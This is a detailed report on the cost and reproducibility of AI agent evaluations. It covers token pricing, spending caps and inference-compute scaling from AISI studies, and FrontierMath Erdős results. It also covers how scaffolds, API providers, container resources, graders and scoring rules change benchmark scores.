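Agent A uses almost twice as many tokens as Agent B but costs less at the first set of prices. It reads 300,000 more tokens than B and writes 50,000 fewer, so it is cheaper whenever writing a token costs more than six times as much as reading one. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the ratio between the two prices can also affect which of two tasks costs more.

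Caching can change the result again. If 400,000 of the tokens A read were cached at a tenth of the normal price, and none of B's were, A would cost $2.85 at the higher prices and would be cheaper than B in both cases. This is a realistic concern because agents reread so much text. Liu and Li cite an analysis of agent runs in which cached text made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost. Gundlach and colleagues also found that cached tokens were a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, but they had to apply current cache prices to older runs because they had no historical ones. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing the prices and the date along with the token counts.

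### Cost per attempt and cost per completed task

An agent that is cheap to run may still be an expensive way to get work done if it often fails. Two averages distinguish these:

cost per attempt = total spending ÷ number of attempts

cost per completed task = total spending ÷ number of tasks completed.

The total includes spending on failed attempts. If an agent attempts each task once, its cost per completed task is its cost per attempt divided by its success rate.

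Suppose agents C and D each attempt 100 tasks once. C spends $20 and completes 20 tasks, while D spends $45 and completes 60. C is cheaper per attempt ($0.20 against $0.45), but D is cheaper per completed task ($0.75 against $1.00).

These figures assume that the user knows which attempts succeeded. If a person has to spend six minutes checking each result, at $50 an hour, every attempt costs another $5. The cost per completed task is then $26.00 for C and $9.08 for D. With checking included, the success rate can matter much more than the price of the model. If C cost only $0.05 per attempt, its cost per completed task would be a third of D's before checking, but $25.25 afterwards.

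Cost per completed task can still be lowest for an agent that solves only the easiest tasks. C may be unable to solve most of the tasks that D completes, however often it tries. A buyer who needs all 100 tasks done should add the cost of finishing the rest another way. If a person charges $30 for each remaining task and checking is free, the whole job costs $2,420 with C and $1,245 with D.

### How prices have changed

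As an example of how expensive a record score can be, Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in December 2024 to run a high-compute version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Their study covers April 2024 to November 2025 and finds that the cost of reaching a given score fell quickly while the cost of reaching the best score rose.

The researchers combined archived token prices with records of how many tokens models had used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified. They then fitted the equation

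log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time,

with the score on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The value of *c* shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. Among models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 on the mathematics problems.

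The evidence for agents is much weaker. SWE-bench Verified was the only agent benchmark of the three, and its estimated 4.7-fold annual fall is based on 13 data points. The 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Some of the progress in scores therefore came with higher spending. On the science questions, the yearly improvement was about half as large when the researchers held cost constant. Among the seven record-setting models alone, however, holding cost constant made no difference, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

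Price cuts like o3's are unusual. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a proprietary model in their data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the listed price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, because better models were released at similar prices. A buyer who stays with the same model may therefore save very little, and a leaderboard's cost comparison probably goes out of date mainly because new models appear.

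It is less clear whether tasks have become cheaper. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it wrote to complete a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability. This differs from the cost per completed task defined above, which divides by the success rate. The estimates use different starting dates and statistical windows. The annual rate was a 36% rise from April 2025, a 120% rise from September 2025 and a 38% fall from March 2026, with each period ending in July 2026. All three estimates are so uncertain that the true change could have been a rise or a fall, partly because Zhu had only a single measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. In the revised paper, Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per task.

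Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. As Zhu explains, the estimate comes from Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier, too few to confirm or refute the estimate. The estimate applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable option, and someone who switches less often would save less.

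### Whether agents cost more as tasks get longer

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that people also need to know what it costs to complete these longer tasks. He suggests comparing the agent's cost with the number of hours a person would need:

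hourly cost = cost of the agent's run ÷ hours of human work.

If agents go from one-hour tasks costing $2 to three-hour tasks costing $6, the hourly cost stays at $2. If the longer tasks cost $18, the hourly cost rises to $6, and if it kept rising, the agent could eventually cost more than a person. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. If so, agents could become able to do long tasks well before it made economic sense to use them.

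Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. An agent may cost more to run because it is doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or because it uses more compute for the same amount of work. Only the second brings the agent's cost closer to what a person would cost for the same work.

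Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Ord by comparing the cost of agents with the cost of human labour. The ratio of agent cost to human cost at each model's 50% time horizon had not increased across successive frontier models. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones, though this comparison leaves out tasks on which a model spent heavily and failed. Time horizons kept doubling about every three months even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, which is strong evidence that rising hourly costs do not explain most of the progress.

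Ord expected the shift toward inference to create a lasting economic burden, because developers can spread the cost of training a model over all its users but pay for inference every time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that inference costs recur, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. This suggests that a task may become much cheaper soon after an agent first manages it, but it doesn't establish what the newest and longest tasks cost, since they require capabilities that earlier models lacked.

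A shortage of computing capacity could interrupt that decline for the best models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that process long conversations. It predicts that frontier models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's frontier models soon.

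## How a spending cap changes the measured ability

An agent can fail a task by submitting a wrong answer or by reaching the spending cap while still working. Both failures score zero, but the agent that ran out of budget might have succeeded with another hour or another ten dollars. Every evaluation has to stop a run at some point, so every score is measured at a particular budget, even if the leaderboard doesn't list it.

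### Why caps cut off the longest tasks first

Suppose an agent can solve every task in a benchmark but needs a million tokens for each hour the task would take a skilled person. With a cap of two million tokens per task, it solves every task of up to two hours and none of the longer ones. Its results are then the same as those of an agent that cannot do the longer tasks at all.

Real agents follow a looser version of this rule. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The token count rose as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that took people twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because these counts come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens,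 the increase probably reflects the work that longer tasks require and not just wasted effort. But individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it in only these two fields.

One of AISI's longest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under a cap of 10 million.

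### Measuring a curve instead of a single score

An evaluator can estimate the score at many token budgets from one set of runs. The evaluator gives every run a large budget and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first produced a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 8 million tokens. The score is 20% at one million tokens, 40% at five million and 60% at ten million. This is an approximation, since an agent told that its budget is small may work differently from one told that it is large.

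If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower limit on what the agent could do. To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, look at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

This gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counts as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve is considered flat if it rose by less than 0.3 points while the budget doubled. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes among the 500 runs add 0.4 points, so the curve counts as still rising. A curve classified as rising may therefore have very little left to gain, and chance can decide how a curve is classified.

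The effect of a spending cap also depends on why runs fail. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. In the version where models learned whether each answer was right, 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, had used up their budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, only about 1% had, and nearly all the rest ended in repeated answers. A bigger budget might have let some of the failed TerminalBench runs succeed but would have made little difference on SWE-Bench Pro.

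### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but not every combination. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on the five main benchmarks, all in the same simple scaffold. The models were three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They added existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other. Each model ran each task five times, and on the main benchmarks it did so under each of two feedback conditions.

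Three features of the set-up let the models use more compute than usual:

- The budget was between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks, and 50 or 100 million on the cybersecurity ones.
- When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier turns with a summary, so that it could keep working beyond the amount of text it can read at once.
- On the main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other it learned only that its answer had been saved.

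For most benchmarks, a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gives partial credit, so the researchers used the best score from each of its runs. The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual published budget and the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
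|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure depends on only 12 tasks.

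The small gains in software came from small budget increases. Published evaluations already allow large budgets for these benchmarks, so the study raised them only 1.4-fold on TerminalBench and 1.9-fold on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. Extra compute therefore helped much more at low budgets than at high ones.

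Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench. Raising the budget about 600-fold added 0.3 points, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The plateau may be due to the test as much as to the models. The models had no tools on this benchmark, and AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the model grading the answers may fail to recognise better ones, or that the scaffold may be unsuitable.

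On the larger cybersecurity benchmark, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with its partner Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

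An evaluator can also spend a fixed total on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse. A tenth of the budget may be too little for a problem that takes a long chain of work, however often the agent starts again.

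### How the cap affects the apparent rate of progress

A cap can hide more of a new model's ability than an old one's. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they could compare and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Much of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks, some of which take more tokens than a low cap allows.

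AISI's July post estimates how a token cap affects time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If horizons doubled every five months at the low cap, they would double about every three months at the higher one.

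These figures come from one set of narrow cybersecurity tasks and a single year of models, so they may not apply elsewhere. Progress is uneven even within AISI's own results, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A low cap doesn't remove the trend, since Redwood Research still found it with capped spending.

### Why more reasoning did not help on HAL

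Results from the HAL leaderboard seem to point the other way. Kapoor and colleagues tested four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy at the higher setting was the same or lower. The abstract reports reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties. If the setting had no effect, chance alone would produce an equal or lower score in at least 18 of the 36 comparisons, on average. The result therefore suggests that more reasoning didn't reliably help, but it is weak evidence that more reasoning lowered accuracy.

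AISI varied the total token budget, which affects how long an agent can keep acting, whereas HAL varied the reasoning setting, which affects how long the model thinks before it acts. An agent can think for longer at every step and still give up after the same number of steps. HAL's higher setting allowed Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning allowance at 16,000 tokens per model call and varied the total budget up to many millions.

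Differences in scoring also explain some of the contrast. AISI's curves can't fall, because a run that has produced a correct answer keeps its credit even if the agent later changes it. HAL compared separate runs and scored only the result each one submitted, so a model could lose credit by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. HAL's models were also mostly older, and AISI and Irregular found that older models gained less from large budgets.

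HAL's other results fit better with AISI's. On six of its nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. This is only a correlation, and a better agent may use more tokens because it gets further before it fails.

### Whether success through retrying shows ability

Evaluators disagree about how much a score means when it took heavy spending to reach. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor and colleagues) calls retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy. It cites AlphaCode, an earlier code-writing system, whose success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

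AISI worries about the opposite mistake, where a regulator judges an unsafe model safe to release because it was tested with too few tokens. Its March post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether a new agent design caused a higher score, which requires a comparison at equal cost. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend comparing successive models at equal budgets. For someone assessing risk, however, success after many retries may matter a great deal even if it reveals little about the agent's design, because an attacker who fails 39 times can still break into a network on the fortieth attempt. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so forty would cost around $400.

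A risk assessor still has to decide where to stop, since few attackers could afford a million attempts. Irregular suggests comparing the cost per success at several caps, again counting the money spent on failed attempts. With a very low cap almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very high cap, much of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose 100 runs produce the following results:

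| Cap per run | Total spending | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $99 | 2 | $49.50 |
| $10 | $700 | 40 | $17.50 |
| $50 | $3,500 | 45 | $77.78 |

The cost per success is lowest with the $10 cap. AISI suggests that evaluators look for this minimum to capture as much capability as possible without overspending. But in this example, the $10 cap would miss five successes that cost an extra $560 each, which a well-funded attacker might pay. Minimizing the cost per success is sensible for a buyer, but a risk assessor should choose a cap based on what an attacker could afford.

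Readers often can't tell which cap an evaluator chose. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including model announcements, benchmark papers and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 69%, no time limit in 77% and no cost cap in 93%.

### When an agent may learn that its answer is right

Feedback can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three main benchmarks, feedback didn't significantly affect whether a run eventually succeeded.

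Such feedback is fair if people using the agent would have the same check. An attacker can see whether an attack worked, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker. Nobody has an equivalent check for an open exam question, because anyone who could recognise the right answer with certainty would have little need to ask the agent. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider feedback most realistic where outside checks already exist. SWE-Bench Pro is harder to judge, because programmers can run their own tests but don't have the hidden ones that supplied the feedback.

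Feedback also lets a model raise its score by guessing. With enough submissions, a model could answer any multiple-choice question by trying every option, so McFadyen and colleagues removed those questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions can also get a wrong answer past an unreliable grader, like the faulty checkers discussed earlier. In the researchers' checks, the grading model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers on the exam. Even at that rate, a model that submitted 100 wrong answers would have about a 5% chance of having at least one accepted.

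Even without feedback, the test isn't fully realistic, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer of each no-feedback run, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another language model could choose among the answers well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

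### FrontierMath Erdős

A recent mathematics benchmark shows how a capped score differs from a search for any solution at all. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Within those limits, an agent can keep working until the checker accepts its proof, which is fair because any mathematician can use the same checker.

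Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, for a score of 3%. The other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, so the zeros show only that these models couldn't produce a checked proof within the limits. Part of the budget goes to translating the mathematics into Lean, which can be a huge task. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

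Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and variations in the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In the official run, Astra solved only the first two problems in the table. It solved both every time for less than $300. Each success on the other three cost more than $300, so the cap separated the two groups. A cap of $700 would have allowed at least one successful attempt at each of the five.

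All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The official run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Epoch AI doesn't treat the five solutions as a benchmark score, because the budgets, set-ups and number of attempts varied. That variation also makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from larger budgets and how much from repeated attempts.

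A fixed budget also makes failures visible. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems someone tried and what the attempts cost. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That total isn't comparable with Astra's score of two, because it includes work by different systems, and possibly by people, under different conditions.

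## Why the same model gets different scores, and how to make results reproducible

Two evaluators can give a model the same budget and still report different scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differ by about ten points. After spending an afternoon on both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which number to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and the version label of one scaffold had changed in the meantime.

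### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI Agents That Matter*, use the narrowest sense of reproducibility, in which the code and data released with a paper are enough to produce its results again. A stricter test is for someone else to repeat the evaluation on their own machines from the published description. The strictest is to change something that could reasonably have been different, such as the scaffold, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

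A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. Rerunning the same code repeats any bugs in it, and an independent repeat may confirm that model A beats model B in one scaffold even though B wins in another. A rerun also usually doesn't give exactly the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points through chance alone.

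### Different tasks under the same name

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI runs the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%. On all 500, it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

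Evaluators also leave tasks out to save money. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that a full run of a large agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model. They consider it rational to use a subset if the evaluator discloses this.

Tasks change between versions too. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, went from 74 tasks to 66 in version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Suppose an agent had solved 50 of the 74 (68%), including only two of the eight that the maintainers removed. It would now score 48 out of 66 (73%) without having improved. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases so that users know what to do with old results. A change in the first number means they must rerun the agents, a change in the second means they must regrade the saved work, and a change in the third means the old scores are still valid.

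Even the same instructions can select different test examples. Batzner and colleagues reran language-model tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework, and compared their results with the official ones. They couldn't do this for one benchmark, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows and HELM had picked different examples.

### The scaffold

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that scores across the three scaffolds tested ranged from about 55% to 72%.

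A single component of the scaffold can affect an agent's score. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on three coding benchmarks, using the same model. One configuration gave the model the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the conversation grew and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The change altered how often the agent succeeded.

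The largest effect on record comes from CORE-Bench Hard, the HAL benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. HAL first tested Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for this benchmark, and reported 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and HAL's team checked his results. They published the comparison in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

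| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent, but almost twice as high as Opus 4.1 when it ran with Claude Code. HAL had documented its original result well enough for others to rerun, but the obvious conclusion that the newer model was worse at this work depended on the scaffold. Claude Code was also cheaper with Opus 4.5, at $87 compared with $169 for CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting, according to HAL's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Both figures are before any discount for cached text.

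Each Claude Code result comes from a single run, and each task is worth 2.2 points. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code, far too many to attribute to chance. Opus 4.1 solved only four fewer, which chance could explain.

HAL's team didn't know why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is some evidence against a general advantage for Claude Code. It measured Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code and GPT-5's in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and neither product seemed to outperform METR's own scaffolds. The gain on CORE-Bench may therefore be due as much to CORE-Agent's weakness as to Claude Code's strength.

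These results undermine HAL's assumption that it could put any model into the same scaffold and attribute differences in scores to the models. If developers train their models to work with particular scaffolds, a shared scaffold will favour some models. But if each developer chooses a scaffold, they can keep adjusting it until the score goes up. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how much the best systems can do. Evaluators who can afford to run both kinds of test should report both sets of scores.

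### Prompts and sampling settings

Evaluators also choose how to word the instructions and what temperature to use, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Epoch AI looked at four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and found that each used different wording for its instructions. Their default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

Epoch tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain the whole range, because the test has only 198 questions and Epoch saw similar variation when it changed nothing. The scores developers report on GPQA Diamond also match those from independent runs. Current reasoning models seem fairly insensitive to prompt and temperature on a simple test like this one, but Epoch warns that prompts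 can matter much more for agents.

### The company that runs the model

Most evaluators use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. The type of API can affect the score. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. Both companies want people to use their APIs, so an independent check would be useful.

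Many companies may offer the same open model. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and the scores depended on the provider in every case. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or incomplete answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One never received the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high. Providers also did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with established ones, which is unfortunate because evaluators are usually in a hurry to test new models.

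In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do. The gaps therefore reflect missing answers as well as bad ones. A company choosing a provider needs to know about both, but a researcher who wants to measure the model should repeat the failed requests. Batzner and colleagues found that HELM's official records for one reasoning test contain only empty answers from the open model Pythia, all scored as zero. Nobody seems to have repeated the requests. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it produced answers and scored low, but above zero.

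Epoch calls both the scaffold and the provider the biggest influence on scores. It measured the scaffold effect on software repair and the provider effect mainly on science questions, so we can't tell from its results which effect is larger.

### The computer the agent works on

An agent runs programs as it works, so its score can depend on the memory and processing power of its environment. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system was more lenient.

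Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource limits. The results for three of them were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

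Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit made some tasks easier. In one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of standard software, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use few resources, while a generous one also rewards agents that rely on resource-intensive tools.

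The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several of its own models but hasn't tested others rigorously. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the API slows down when it is busy, but it hasn't measured this.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource amounts for each task: a guaranteed minimum and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ only by chance. Until evaluators publish and match these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points. Terminal-Bench used this method to set the resources for version 4.0 and also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach.

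### The grader

Graders can give the same work different scores, or mark correct work as wrong. Batzner and colleagues cite an early example from language models, in which two evaluation harnesses gave Meta's LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On CORE-Bench, grading errors hid part of Opus 4.5's performance even after the change of scaffold. The benchmark's designers had reproduced each paper three times and accepted any answer within the range predicted from the results. This allowed for normal variation, but when all three results were identical, the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. On other tasks, the instructions were vague and the grader rejected valid interpretations. HAL's team checked eight affected tasks by hand and marked Opus 4.5's answers as correct. They also removed a ninth task because a dataset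 it needed was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

The change of scaffold therefore added about 36 points, and the corrected grading added about 18. HAL's page shows a manually checked score only for this agent, so comparing its 95% with the other agents' automatic scores would be unfair. Some of those scores might also rise if they were checked manually.

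These errors had been easy to miss when the best agents scored around 20%. If a grader wrongly rejects a fifth of correct answers, an agent that solves 20% of tasks loses 4 points, while one that solves 95% loses 19.

### The scoring rule

Evaluators can also get very different percentages from the same graded work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in desktop applications, such as collecting information from several programs to produce a document. It divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, and gives partial credit, because under pass-or-fail scoring an agent that misses only the last check would get the same zero as one that achieves nothing.

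If *s* is the share of credit that an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, the two scores are

partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) ÷ number of tasks

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ number of tasks.

The partial score is never lower than the full-completion score, but it can be much higher, and the two can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, an agent that finishes half the tasks and earns no credit on the rest scores 50 on both, while an agent that earns 90% of the credit on every task but finishes none has a partial score of 90 and a full-completion score of zero.

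*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for two versions of a computer-using agent. The smaller version scored 18.5 for full completion and 48.4 with partial credit, and the larger one scored 21.2 and 53.3. The smaller version therefore earned about 37% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish. A reader who saw only the 48.4 couldn't tell how many tasks it had finished.

Two partial scores may not be comparable either. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the same two formulas for OSWorld 2.0 but covers only the 82 of 108 tasks that work offline in the 8 August 2026 release. One of the 82 failed during set-up, and the researchers counted it as zero, which could lower a score by up to 1.2 points. They disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

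### Five causes of irreproducible results

Kapoor and colleagues ran into many of these problems in 2024, when they tried to reproduce published results on HumanEval and WebArena. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. *AI Agents That Matter* gives five causes:

1. **Evaluation scripts don't suit every agent.** When a benchmark's script has a bug or makes the wrong assumptions about how an agent works, the agent's developer writes another one, and the results may no longer be comparable.
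2. **Developers test agents on benchmarks designed for language models.** Three of HumanEval's 164 problems lack the example tests that many agents use to check their work. The developers of Reflexion and LATS removed such problems, while LDB's developers wrote the missing tests. A popular leaderboard listed these results together.
3. **Agents are expensive to run.** At the limit of $4 per task that one team set, a single pass through SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, so developers rarely repeat evaluations or report error margins. Many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs that Kapoor and colleagues made.
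4. **The environment can affect the result.** WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post. If an evaluator runs the posting tasks one after another, they are much more likely to fail. This affected the evaluation of STeP, then the top agent on the WebArena leaderboard.
5. **Without a standard procedure, small errors creep in.** The developers of LATS and STeP both counted some failed tasks as successes. They also left out a few tasks, one in the case of LATS and eight in the case of STeP.

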